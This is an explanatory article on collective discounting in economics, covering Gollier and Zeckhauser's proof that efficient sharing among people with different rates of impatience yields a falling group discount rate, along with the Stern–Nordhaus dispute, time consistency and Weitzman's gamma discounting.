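# Gollier and Zeckhauser on combining different time preferences, and why the group's discount rate falls with time

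## What a discount rate is, and why a group has no obvious one

Discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. Economists discount whenever costs and benefits fall at different dates, as they do with a dam, a pension scheme or a cut in carbon emissions. For one person, the standard model uses a single yearly rate. A group whose members have different rates has no obvious single rate, and over long periods the choice of rate can determine whether a project looks excellent or worthless. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2005), the economists Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser proved that if each member discounts at a constant rate and the group shares its resources efficiently, then under a standard assumption about preferences the group should discount at a rate that falls as the time horizon lengthens.

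The discount factor is the weight that someone gives today to one unit of benefit at a later date. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which that factor shrinks. If the rate is constant, the factor after *t* years is exp(−rate × *t*), so it falls by the same proportion every year.

| Constant rate per year | Weight after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.135 |
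| 3% | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Suppose a programme requires giving up one unit of wellbeing now and yields 100 units in 200 years. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the future benefit is worth 13.5 units today, far more than the unit given up. At 3 percent it is worth about 0.25 units, and at 5 percent about 0.005. After one year, a unit of benefit has a weight of 0.99 at 1 percent and 0.97 at 3 percent, a gap few people would argue over. After 200 years, the weight at 1 percent is 55 times the weight at 3 percent.

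### Impatience and growing richer

A person may discount the future for two quite different reasons. One is impatience: the benefit comes later, and for that reason alone counts for less. The other is that people may be richer by then, so that an extra dollar does less good. The Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928, adds the two together:

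r = δ + γg

Here δ is the rate of impatience, or pure time preference, which applies to wellbeing itself, and g is the growth rate of consumption per head. The curvature γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person consumes more. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and at γ = 2 it is worth a quarter as much. The sum, r, is the consumption discount rate, which applies to future goods or money.

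The rule follows in two steps. An extra dollar is worth, to a person who consumes *c*, an amount proportional to *c* raised to the power −γ, so if consumption grows at g per year, the dollar's value falls at γg per year. Impatience lowers it by a further δ per year. If δ = 1 percent, γ = 1 and g = 2 percent, then r = 3 percent. A dollar's worth of goods 200 years away then has the weight 0.0025 from the table, which is the product of 0.135 for impatience and 0.018 for people being 55 times richer by then. A unit of *wellbeing* at that date has the weight 0.135 however rich the recipient is, because the factor of 0.018 only converts goods into wellbeing.

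Gollier and Zeckhauser's theorem concerns δ, the group's rate of impatience. Its connection with the market interest rate, r, is simple only in a special case set out in *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2003), where the two rates are equal because there is no growth and no risk. Otherwise, r can rise or fall because growth prospects change, even if everyone is equally impatient.

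### How much people differ

The theorem matters only if people have different values of δ. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the early 1990s, when the US armed forces were shrinking and more than 65,000 people who were leaving had to choose between a lump sum and an annuity. Pleeter and Warner (2001), in *The Personal Discount Rate*, used those choices to estimate each person's discount rate. The annuity was the better deal for anyone whose rate was below the break-even rate, which was more than 17 percent a year. Most people still took the lump sum, which saved taxpayers $1.7 billion. The estimated rates varied with age, education, race, sex and number of dependants, among other things. Pleeter and Warner summarise the range as 0 to over 30 percent, but Gollier and Zeckhauser, who cite the study as evidence of how much people differ, give it as 0 to 70 percent.

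The study is valuable because real choices over large sums are rare in this field, but choices about money are a poor guide to δ. Someone who pays 20 percent a year on credit-card debt has good reason to take the lump sum however patient they are, and so does someone who doubts that the annuity will arrive. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, therefore separate studies of "money earlier or later" from those in which people choose the dates of actual consumption or effort. Implied rates also depend heavily on circumstances. When service members faced a lump-sum choice under a later scheme, with years of warning, their decisions implied far lower rates, averaging around 5.7 percent. A span of 70 points therefore almost certainly overstates how much people differ in impatience itself.

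*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports results from the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience among 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers offered each person five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in twelve months, adjusting the later sum after each answer to approach the amount at which the person had no preference between the two. They also asked how willing people were to give something up now to benefit more later. Differences between countries accounted for only 13.5 percent of the variation in patience, and the rest was among people in the same country.

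Some of that remainder must be noise, because careless answers add to the variation within a country but hardly change its average. The index also ranks people by patience without giving anyone's annual rate. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a shared national δ that a finance ministry could look up. The argument doesn't need differences as large as those in the military study. Two people with discount rates of 1 and 1.5 percent would seem nearly identical in any experiment lasting a year, but the values they place today on a benefit two centuries away differ by a factor of 2.7.

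### How much experts differ

The dispute over the Stern Review suggests that specialists, like the public, disagree about how much weight to give the future. The review, a study of the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who had built some of the first economic models of the climate, traced that conclusion to a single assumption, Stern's rate of impatience of 0.1 percent a year. Nordhaus used 1.5 percent in the version of his own model that he published soon afterwards. At these rates, wellbeing a century away has a weight of about 0.90 for Stern and 0.22 for Nordhaus; at two centuries the weights are 0.82 and 0.05.

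Their overall rates lay further apart still. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, put Stern's consumption discount rate at 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's at 4.5 percent. The Ramsey rule shows where the gap of 3.1 points comes from. Stern took γ = 1, so his 1.4 percent consists of 0.1 for impatience and 1.3 for growth. Nordhaus's 4.5 percent, less 1.5 for impatience, leaves 3 points for the growth term. Rather less than half of the quarrel, then, was about δ. (The vocabulary hides this: Nordhaus uses "social discount rate" for δ, while Drupp and colleagues use the same phrase for r.)

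Stern argues for a rate near zero on the ethical ground that a person's wellbeing does not matter less because they were born later. Ramsey and the economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod held the same view. For Stern, the only legitimate reason to discount wellbeing is that the person may never exist, so his rate of 0.1 percent represents roughly the yearly chance that humanity dies out, or a little under 10 percent over a century.

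Nordhaus had two main replies. The first was that δ and γ have to be chosen together if a model is to match the returns and growth that economists observe. If capital returns 5 percent and consumption grows at 2 percent, for example, γ = 1 requires δ = 3 percent, and γ = 2 requires δ = 1 percent. Stern had taken a low value for both. Nordhaus's second reply was an example in which scientists find a wrinkle in the climate system that will cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards. At Stern's rate, Nordhaus calculated, it would be worth paying about $7 trillion today to remove it, because the tiny losses add up over centuries with almost no discounting. He thought this absurd, and noted that one could start from other ethical principles, such as a duty on each generation to leave as much capital as it inherited.

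The example does show how much a near-zero δ matters. The argument from market returns is weaker than it looks if the question is what the living owe the unborn, since interest rates reflect only bargains among living people. The main dispute is whether δ is a fact about behaviour or a moral judgement, and experts have not settled it. When Drupp and colleagues asked scholars who had published on discounting what rate of pure time preference they would recommend, the most common answer among 180 was zero, and 38 percent gave a figure between 0 and 0.1 percent. But the median was 0.5 percent, the mean 1.1 percent and the highest 8 percent. Four in five thought that both ethical considerations and forecast market returns should influence the overall discount rate.

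A soldier who takes the lump sum expresses a taste about his own life, and nobody has to say he is mistaken. An economist who recommends a discount rate of 1.5 percent for climate policy is making a judgement about what society should do, and an economist who recommends 0.1 percent thinks that judgement is wrong. A method for combining tastes may therefore work badly for combining judgements.

### Terms for describing a group's choice

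Ruth and Sam form a group of two. Ruth's rate of impatience is 1 percent and Sam's is 5 percent. A division of resources between them is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can change it to help one without hurting the other. If Sam would give up two loaves next year for one today, and Ruth would gladly accept, then their current division is not efficient.

Many divisions are efficient, including some that leave Sam with almost nothing. To pick one, economists imagine a planner who chooses the division with the largest weighted sum of the members' lifetime wellbeing. The weight she puts on each member's wellbeing is that member's *Pareto weight*. A planner who uses weights of 0.8 for Ruth and 0.2 for Sam will give Ruth more than a planner who uses 0.5 for each. Efficiency doesn't determine which weights are fair.

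A *representative agent* is an imaginary single person whose choices match those of the group. If Ruth and Sam together would accept a postponement of their joint income exactly when a person with a 2 percent rate would, that person represents them for that decision. The agent's rate of impatience is the collective rate. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that such an agent exists for any efficient division, provided that each member's lifetime wellbeing is a sum of separate amounts for each date. The agent's preferences depend on the Pareto weights, which set how much the division favours each member, so the same group can have a different representative agent for each set of weights.

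A planner is *time-consistent* if, when a later date arrives, she still wants to carry out the plan she made earlier. A planner who commissions a bridge this year and abandons it half-built next year, having learned nothing new, is not time-consistent. Differences in patience can easily produce such a reversal. Suppose that Ruth and Sam will share a common benefit and that the planner averages their discount factors with equal weights. For a choice between this year and next, her rate is 3 percent. For a choice between year 100 and year 101, it is only about 1.1 percent, because Sam's discount factor is by then close to zero and the average depends almost entirely on Ruth's. So she plans today to make an investment in year 100 that returns 2 percent by year 101. When year 100 comes, she starts again with equal weights, so her rate for the coming year is 3 percent and she cancels the investment.

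A planner can fix this by changing the weights over time. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, a survey by Pakhnin (2021), shows that she will keep to her original plan if she adjusts each member's weight in line with that member's discount factor. In this example, she would have to enter year 100 with a weight of 0.98 on Ruth and 0.02 on Sam, so she would no longer be treating the two alike at every date.

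### The choice of a method

Ruth gives a benefit 200 years away a weight of 0.135, and Sam gives it 0.00005. If they average their rates, they get 3 percent and a weight of 0.0025. If they average their discount factors, as Martin Weitzman did with the rates that economists recommended to him, they get 0.068, which is 27 times as much. If the benefit can be divided, they could instead let Sam take more now in exchange for leaving Ruth more later, which is the case Gollier and Zeckhauser's theorem covers. With a third member at 3 percent, they could vote, though Pakhnin reports that when people vote over whole plans for a shared resource, a majority can usually overturn any plan on offer. A follower of Stern would object to all of these methods and decide on ethical grounds, arguing that neither Ruth's patience nor Sam's impatience has any bearing on how much people two centuries from now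 should count.

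## Gollier and Zeckhauser: efficient sharing makes the group's rate fall

Gollier and Zeckhauser showed that the collective rate falls because of the exchange in which Sam takes more now and Ruth takes more later. Patient members have a larger share of the group's income at later dates, so the group's choices about those dates depend more on their preferences.

### The model

The group has the same members throughout. At each date it receives an income that everyone knows in advance, and it must share out that income immediately because it cannot store anything. Each member discounts wellbeing at their own constant rate δ. At the outset, the members agree on a plan, which can be any Pareto-efficient one. Free borrowing and lending would produce such a plan, and so would a planner with any set of Pareto weights.

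The only trait that matters besides impatience is how readily a person accepts ups and downs in consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser call this the tolerance for consumption fluctuations, T. They define it as T = −u′/u″, where u′ is the value of an extra unit of consumption and u″ is the rate at which that value changes as consumption rises. If consumption rises by 1 percent of T, an extra unit loses about 1 percent of its value. For someone with constant curvature γ, T is consumption divided by γ. A person who eats 100 loaves a year has a T of 100 loaves if γ = 1, and 50 if γ = 2.

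### From efficient sharing to a falling rate

At each date, an efficient planner divides income so that one more unit would do equal good, by her weights, in anybody's hands. For every member,

Pareto weight × exp(−δ*t*) × u′(*c*) = *p*

where *c* is the member's consumption and *p* is the value, seen from today, of one more unit of total income at date *t*. If the left side were larger for Sam than for Ruth, the planner could raise the weighted sum by moving a loaf from Ruth to Sam.

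Now hold total income constant and let time pass. The left side shrinks at δ per year because of the member's impatience. If the member's consumption is growing by *c*′ per year, it shrinks by a further *c*′/T, because an extra loaf is worth less to someone who has more. The speed at which *p* shrinks is, by definition, the collective rate, δv. Since *p* is the same for everyone, δv = δ + *c*′/T for each member, or

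*c*′ = T(δv − δ)

Members who are more patient than the group have rising consumption, and members who are less patient have falling consumption. Because total income is constant, the rises and falls cancel out. Setting the sum of the *c*′ terms to zero gives

δv = ΣTδ / ΣT

So the collective rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted by T. This is because an efficient plan also divides any extra income in proportion to T, so members with a high T gain or lose the most when the group moves income from one date to another. If Ruth were patient but had no tolerance for fluctuations, she would want the same consumption every year. Sam would then absorb every change in the group's income, and the collective rate would be his.

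The members' own rates never change, so δv can move only if the values of T do. A member's T changes by T′*c*′ per year, where T′ is the change in T as consumption rises by one unit. Differentiating the average and replacing *c*′ with T(δv − δ) gives

slope of δv = −ΣT·T′(δ − δv)² / ΣT

T and the squared terms cannot be negative, so the sign depends on T′. The collective rate falls over time if T rises with consumption, stays constant if T is constant (as with exponential utility), and rises if T falls with consumption.

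Economists usually assume that T rises. In the theory of risk, this assumption is called *decreasing absolute risk aversion*, and it means that a gamble over a fixed sum, say $100, troubles people less as they get richer. The proof needs no stronger assumption, such as that patient people are more tolerant of fluctuations than impatient ones or that T rises in a straight line. The result also holds if the members' own rates fall with time, provided they can commit to the plan at the start.

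Gollier and Zeckhauser built on three earlier results. Robert Wilson's theory of syndicates (1968) showed how a group should share a risky payoff, with the more risk-tolerant members taking more of the fluctuation. Much of the mathematics also applies when dates replace uncertain outcomes. Mark Rubinstein (1974) combined different rates of impatience, but only for two periods and for exponential and logarithmic utility. Robert Becker (1992) observed that a group of people with constant discount rates generally does not have a constant rate itself. In 2005, Gollier and Zeckhauser added a general condition for whether the group's rate rises or falls over time.

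### Two people at 1 and 5 percent

Suppose Ruth discounts the future at 1 percent and Sam at 5 percent. They share a constant total income, and both have logarithmic utility and equal Pareto weights. T then equals consumption, so each person's rate counts toward the group's rate in proportion to their share of the income. Under the sharing condition, Ruth's consumption at time *t* is exp(0.04*t*) times Sam's.

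| Year | Ruth's share of income | Collective rate | Collective rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 50 | 88% | 1.48% | 2.08% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.07% | 1.48% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 1.00% | 1.07% |

With γ = 2 the fall takes exactly twice as long, because both people want smoother consumption and their shares shift more slowly.

Each of these rates applies to a single year. The weight that the group gives today to a benefit 200 years away depends on the rates in all the years in between. With logarithmic utility, that weight is 0.068, the same figure that Weitzman's method of averaging discount factors gives. The match is exact only in this case. At γ = 2 the weight is 0.035, and as γ increases it approaches 0.0025, the weight at a constant 3 percent, because people who insist on smooth consumption hardly trade across time.

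### Larger gaps and larger groups

In their 2005 paper, Gollier and Zeckhauser pair a member whose discount rate is 5 percent with one whose rate is 20 percent. They set γ at 0.1, so neither member minds fluctuations in consumption much. The impatient member consumes nearly everything at first and the patient member nearly everything later, with the switch a little after year 9. The collective rate falls from about 18 percent in year 8 to 6 percent in year 11. The drop is this abrupt because γ is very low. If γ were 2, the same pair's collective rate would start at 15 percent and still be 7.6 percent after 30 years.

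Another example has a large population whose rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 percent, so that low rates are common and high ones increasingly rare. The Pareto weights are proportional to δ raised to a power η. Gollier and Zeckhauser explained in their 2003 working version why η = 1 is one conception of fairness. An impatient person's discount factors add up to a smaller total over an endless life than a patient person's do, and a Pareto weight proportional to δ exactly offsets the difference. With η = 1 and γ = 2, the collective rate is

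δv = 3 / (*t* + 40)

The group's rate starts at 7.5 percent, above the population's mean, because impatient people consume the most at first. It falls to 5 percent in year 20, 3 percent in year 60 and 1.25 percent in year 200. A unit of benefit 200 years away has a weight of 0.0046, about 100 times what a constant 5 percent rate would give it. In the 2003 version, Gollier and Zeckhauser concluded that governments should use about 7.5 percent for the short term and a rate approaching zero for the very long term, and conceded that the long-term rate "would elevate eyebrows".

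The collective rate approaches zero because the assumed distribution includes people with rates arbitrarily close to zero. In a finite group, it falls no further than the lowest individual rate. The collective rate for the distant future therefore depends on the few most patient members, about whom surveys and experiments provide the least information.

A group that can save or invest has more choices than the model allows. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, let the group choose its total consumption as well as the shares, drawing on a resource that grows, such as a forest or a stock of capital. The collective rate still tends to the lowest rate in the group. If all members have the same constant γ, the collective rate follows the same path however fast the resource grows.

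Total income can also affect the collective rate. It has no effect in the examples so far because T rises with consumption at the same pace for everyone. If T rises faster for patient members, extra income gives their rates more weight in the average, and a richer group is more patient. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's example, one member has a discount rate of 5 percent and a γ of 1, and the other has a rate of 20 percent and a γ of 10. Doubling this group's income lowers the collective rate at every horizon. If the impatient member had the lower γ, a richer group would be less patient.

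### Why the impatient end up poor

By year 100 Sam has 2 percent of the income, and his share keeps shrinking. In his 1928 work on saving, Ramsey similarly conjectured that in the long run the most patient people would own all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level. Truman Bewley proved a harsher version in 1982 for an economy in which people can borrow freely against future income. Pakhnin explains that the less patient borrow to consume more early on and have to repay later, so their consumption falls towards zero. This happens under every Pareto-efficient division, however slightly people differ in patience, and it leads Pakhnin to doubt whether efficiency is a sensible goal for such a group.

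A slight difference in rates takes a very long time to matter. If Sam's rate were 1.1 percent, Ruth's share would take about 2,200 years to reach 90 percent. More importantly, Sam is poor later because he chose to consume early, and he has already enjoyed that consumption.

That reply is sound for some Pareto weights and not for others. With the equal weights of the example, Sam's share of the income starts at half and falls from there. He gets no larger share early on to make up for the smaller one later, so he would have been better off with a fixed half share. Equal weights favour Ruth because her discount factors add up to 100 over an endless life and Sam's to only 20.

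With logarithmic utility, weights proportional to δ (one-sixth for Ruth and five-sixths for Sam) lead to the same division as a market in which each person starts with a right to half of every year's income and the two then trade freely. Sam takes 83 percent of the income at the outset and stays ahead of Ruth for 40 years, but his share falls to 8 percent by year 100. Here he chose his path by trading, and he prefers it to a fixed half. The collective rate starts higher, at 4.3 percent, and falls to 2.6 percent in year 50 and 1.3 percent in year 100. The choice of weights therefore determines whether Sam has a complaint and how high the rate is for the first few decades, but the rate still falls to the same final level.

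Over a century or more, though, "Sam" can only be a family or an institution. The people living on 8 percent of the income would be descendants who never saw the prosperous early years and never agreed to pay for them. Real economies offer some protection, because lenders will not accept a grandchild's wages as security. In 1980, Becker studied an economy without borrowing and found that the most patient still ended up with all the capital, but the others kept at least part of their wages. Without borrowing, however, the division is no longer Pareto-efficient, so the theorem does not directly apply.

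### Keeping to the plan

A falling rate also seems likely to lead to reversals like the one in the common-benefit case, where Ruth and Sam's planner cancelled an investment she had planned. If the two share out income instead, the same could happen to an investment in year 50 that returns 2 percent a year later.

Gollier and Zeckhauser argued in 2003 that the group has no time-consistency problem unless some of its members are themselves inconsistent. They pointed out that when year 50 arrives, the rest of the original plan is still efficient, though for a different set of Pareto weights. Heal and Millner wrote that the same kind of plan is *not* time-consistent if the planner is free to revise it. The two claims are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the weights the planner uses in year 50.

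| In year 50 | Planner updates the weights | Planner resets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on Ruth and Sam | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| Ruth's share of income | 88% | 50% |
| Collective rate for the coming year | 1.48% | 3% |
| Investment returning 2% | goes ahead | cancelled |

Updating is the adjustment by each member's discount factor that keeps a planner consistent. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derived it from efficient sharing rather than imposing it to get consistency, in a model where the group also decides how much to save.

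Resetting the weights moves 38 percent of the group's income from Ruth to Sam in year 50. Heal and Millner found this disturbing, since it rewards impatience and penalises patience. They also showed that the members would never agree to it unanimously. If a change in year 50 could help one member and hurt nobody, the group could have written it into its plan at the start. Since each member's preferences are consistent, the change would have done the same then, so the original plan would not have been efficient, contrary to the assumption. Any revision therefore hurts somebody, in this case Ruth, and if every change needs her consent, the plan stands. Heal and Millner call such a plan "renegotiation-proof".

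Five years later, Millner and Heal (2018) explicitly distinguished updating from resetting in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*. They imagine 60-year-old twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each of them half. If the planner updates the weights, she never needs to come back. If she resets them, she returns after ten years, finds that Ada has spent most of her share, and gives her part of Bertha's savings so that the twins have equal amounts again. Millner and Heal expect most people to side with Bertha. They add that the choice between the rules is a moral one, because the way each twin spends her own money is compatible with either rule.

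They also offer a reading of the updated weights that makes them look less like a punishment. A planner who adds up each twin's wellbeing over the whole period since the inheritance, past years included, and never changes the weights on those totals, will make exactly the same decisions as one who updates. Ada's good decade stays on the books. (Their proof presented updating as the only way to make a weighted sum of this kind consistent. In a correction published under the same title, Ma (2023) gave an example showing that it is sufficient but not always necessary.)

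Some evidence suggests that families behave this way. In a 2014 study of household spending cited by Millner and Heal, Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model with fixed weights and a single discount factor for the whole household. They found considerable support for a model in which the members' weights change over time, as updating requires.

The case for updating is strongest when the same people are present throughout, like the twins. Millner and Heal contrast them with a country that discovers a large oil deposit, where each generation must decide how fast to extract it. Each generation has its own mix of patient and impatient citizens, and later generations never agreed to the original plan. Millner and Heal find resetting the more plausible description of what such a country will do. Each generation would then start again at the high end of the curve, and could cancel the long-term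 investments its predecessors had planned for it.

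## Weitzman's gamma discounting: averaging what experts recommend

Gollier and Zeckhauser's theorem is about people with different time preferences. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, found that the discount rate falls over time in nearly the same way when a single decision-maker must choose a rate without knowing which one is right.

### An unknown rate

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, treated the long-run return on capital as unknown, because it depends on technology, growth, the state of the environment and much else that nobody can foresee. His planner assigns a probability to each possible rate and works out what a future dollar is worth today at that rate. She then values the dollar at the probability-weighted average of those present values, which means she averages discount factors rather than rates.

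Suppose the return on capital will be either 1 percent or 5 percent forever, with equal chances. A dollar due in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1 percent and less than 1 cent at 5 percent, or about 19 cents on average. Discounting at the average rate of 3 percent would make it worth 5 cents. The implied year-to-year rate falls from 3 percent at the start to 1.07 percent in year 100, as it did for Ruth and Sam with logarithmic utility, although the two rates remain equally likely. At still longer horizons, it approaches the lowest rate the planner thinks possible.

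The argument works only if the uncertainty lasts. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Declining Discount Rates* that the effective rate would be constant if each year's rate were an independent draw from the same distribution. Weitzman answered the suggestion that interest rates always return to some long-run average by arguing that people have to estimate that average, and their estimate is uncertain.

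### The survey of 2,160 economists

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) replaced the planner's probabilities with the opinions of 2,160 economists. He asked them by email what real interest rate to use for projects that would limit climate change, "taking all relevant considerations into account". *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) reports that he told them a "gut feeling" would do. The answers ranged from −3 to 27 percent. *The Discounting Premium Puzzle* (Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng, 2022) gives their mean as 3.96 percent and standard deviation as 2.94 percent.

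Plotted by frequency, the answers closely resembled a gamma distribution, which starts at zero, rises to a single hump and has a long tail to the right. That shape gives the method its name and makes the average easy to calculate. If the rates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average discount factor after *t* years is (1 + *t*σ²/μ) raised to the power −μ²/σ². The rate at which it shrinks is

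R(*t*) = μ / (1 + *t*σ²/μ)

The more the economists disagree, the faster the rate falls. If they all agreed, σ would be zero and the rate would stay at μ. For practical use, Weitzman rounded the curve to a schedule of 4 percent for the first 5 years, 3 percent up to year 25, 2 percent up to year 75, 1 percent up to year 300 and zero after that. The table uses a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent.

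| Year | Rate from the formula | Rate in the schedule | Weight today, from the formula | Weight today at a constant 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.9% | 2% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.7% | 1% | 0.048 | 0.0003 |

The gamma curve simplifies the arithmetic, but it also leaves out negative rates, and at least one economist answered −3 percent. At that rate, a benefit 200 years away counts about 400 times as much as the same benefit today. Even among 2,160 economists, this one answer would add 0.19 to the average discount factor, roughly four times the entire average under the gamma curve. Averaging discount factors is therefore extremely sensitive to the lowest answers, and somebody has to decide which of them to take seriously.

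Economists now recommend lower rates than they did in Weitzman's survey. When Gollier and colleagues asked economists what rate to use for climate damages, the mean answer was 2.28 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.22 percent. With these figures, the gamma formula gives a rate of 0.7 percent in year 100. A benefit in that year gets a weight of 0.30, up from 0.12 with Weitzman's figures.

### The link with Gollier and Zeckhauser

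The model of efficient sharing can produce the same formula. Suppose that members' rates of impatience follow a gamma distribution, that all members have the same γ and equal Pareto weights, and that total income is constant. Efficient sharing then makes each member's consumption at time *t* proportional to exp(−δ*t*/γ). The collective rate is the average of δ weighted by consumption, which comes to

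δv = μ / (1 + *t*σ²/(γμ))

With γ = 1, the group's discount rate equals Weitzman's R(*t*). With γ = 2, it falls to 1.9 percent in year 100 instead of year 50. The two rates match at γ = 1 for any distribution of individual rates, because each member's share of consumption is then proportional to their discount factor, and Weitzman's average also weights each opinion in proportion to its discount factor.

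The match also depends on equal Pareto weights, which favour patient members such as Ruth. Freeman and Groom describe a model by Elyès Jouini and colleagues in which experts with logarithmic utility trade. The market rate in that model matches the rate implied by the simple average of discount factors only if wealth multiplied by rate of impatience is the same for every expert. An expert with a rate of 1 percent would have to start five times as rich as one with a rate of 5 percent. If all members start with equal wealth, the gamma distribution in the table gives a collective rate of 6.25 percent initially, 2.9 percent in year 50 and 1.9 percent in year 100.

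Gollier and Zeckhauser wrote in 2003 that the basis for their recommendation "strongly differs" from Weitzman's, and their 2005 paper does not cite him. In their model, Sam gives up later consumption in exchange for earlier consumption. An economist who recommends 8 percent to Weitzman gets nothing in exchange when her answer loses its influence on the discount rate for the year 2200. Her answer is also a judgement rather than a taste.

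Gollier and Zeckhauser combine rates of impatience, while the economists in the survey recommended consumption discount rates, which include an allowance for growth. Suppose everyone agrees that consumption will grow at 2 percent a year and that γ is 1. Differences in patience can then lower the consumption discount rate only to 2 percent plus the lowest δ in the group. The gamma curve falls towards zero because it also averages over opinions about growth. An economist who answered 1 percent may care a great deal about future people, or may expect the economy to stagnate.

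### Forecasts or value judgements

Freeman and Groom show that the slope of the curve depends partly on whether the economists disagree about facts, such as whether the economy will stagnate, or about ethics. If they were giving their ethical views, a larger survey would measure the disagreement more precisely without reducing it. In that case, averaging discount factors is defensible, though contentious. The economist Geoffrey Heal points out that several plausible rules for collective choice, including majority voting, would select the median instead. Drupp and colleagues report that the median in the 2001 survey was 3 percent, and it would stay at 3 percent at every horizon.

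If the economists were forecasting future interest rates, their errors would partly cancel out. For a horizon of *H* years and *n* independent, unbiased forecasts, the planner should use an average rate of

μ − σ²*H* / (2*n*)

With 2,160 such forecasts and a standard deviation of 3 percent, the rate over 100 years is only 0.002 percentage points below the mean. Real forecasters share data and methods, so Freeman and Groom also tried much smaller effective numbers. Even if the whole survey contained only as much information as 12 independent experts, the average rate over 400 years would still be 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under gamma discounting. The choice between the two readings changes the social cost of carbon, the total damage from emitting one more tonne, by a factor of three.

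The forecasting calculation assumes that economists as a group are unbiased. If nearly all of them underestimate the risk of a century of stagnation, surveying more economists won't correct the error, and a nearly flat curve reflects too much confidence.

A planner who changes her plan because she has learned the true interest rate is acting consistently. If the disagreement is moral, however, the problem of reversals returns, because a planner who takes a new poll of economists in 2100 will again weight every opinion equally.

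Weitzman did not ask for reasons, so the survey probably contains both kinds of answer. Freeman and Groom add that even an ethical recommendation usually relies on a forecast of growth, which will turn out to be right or wrong. This suggests that gamma discounting exaggerates the fall in the discount rate, but the survey responses are not enough to tell by how much.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

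Gollier raised a more basic doubt in 2004. Suppose again that rates of 1 and 5 percent are equally likely, and that a project costs $1 million today and pays $20 million in 100 years. With the average discount factor of 0.187, the payment is worth $3.7 million today, so the project looks excellent. But if the planner invested the $1 million elsewhere, it would grow to $2.7 million at 1 percent or $148 million at 5 percent. The average is about $76 million, which makes the project look terrible. If she always compares future values, her discount rate rises with the horizon, towards the *highest* possible rate. Gollier wrote of his own method and Weitzman's, "I believe that we are both wrong, because our criteria are arbitrary".

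Gollier and Weitzman (2009) solved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by noting that both calculations ignore how rich people will be in each scenario. In their model, people learn the true rate immediately after the investment decision and adjust their saving to it. With logarithmic utility, consumption in year 100 is then 55 times higher if the rate is 5 percent than if it is 1 percent, so an extra dollar does one fifty-fifth as much good. Weighting each scenario by the good an extra dollar does lowers the alternative investment's average future value from $76 million to $5.3 million. The $20 million project is therefore worth doing after all, and the present-value method gives the same answer, because $5.3 million multiplied by 0.187 is $1 million.

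Averaging discount factors is exactly right in this model only for logarithmic utility. With other utility functions, the planner has to adjust the probabilities for how much an extra dollar is worth today in each scenario. This adjustment changes the initial discount rate, but the rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

### When growth and interest rates move together

The joint solution depends on everyone learning the truth at once. Gollier (2014), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, called this unrealistic and asked what happens when people learn about growth only gradually.

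If a safe payment is due in 60 years, its value in year 30 will depend on the interest rate at that time. If growth has been poor and people expect it to remain poor, the interest rate will be low, and the right to the payment will be worth a lot when people need money most. The payment therefore works as insurance, but gamma discounting averages the possible values in year 30 without counting this benefit. As a result, it undervalues the payment and gives a discount rate that is too high.

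In one of Gollier's examples, γ is 2 and people learn the permanent growth rate after 30 years. The efficient average rate for a benefit 180 years away is 1.42 percent, while gamma discounting gives 1.94 percent. The benefit is worth about two and a half times as much at the efficient rate as at the gamma rate. If good growth tended to follow bad, gamma rates would instead be too low.

Gollier concluded that no preference of the standard kind, in which a planner maximises expected discounted utility, supports the rule in general. For any utility function, he could construct an economy in which the rule gives the wrong rates. Assuming a risk-neutral planner does not help either, because her γ is zero. The Ramsey rule then makes the interest rate equal to δ, so there are no uncertain rates to average.

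This is a strong objection to the formula but a weak one to falling rates, because the correct rates in Gollier's main examples fall further than gamma rates do. Weitzman had already changed his method in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009) to weight scenarios by the value of an extra dollar in each. Gollier's objection concerns uncertain interest rates, and he sets aside cases in which people simply differ in patience.

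His result applies only to safe benefits. If a project's benefits are largest when people are rich, the planner should add a risk premium to the discount rate. Gollier and colleagues explain that lasting shocks to growth increase this premium at long horizons, so the total rate may rise or fall. This matters for climate policy because most climate-economy models assume that damages grow in proportion to the economy.

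### Averaging the public's preferences

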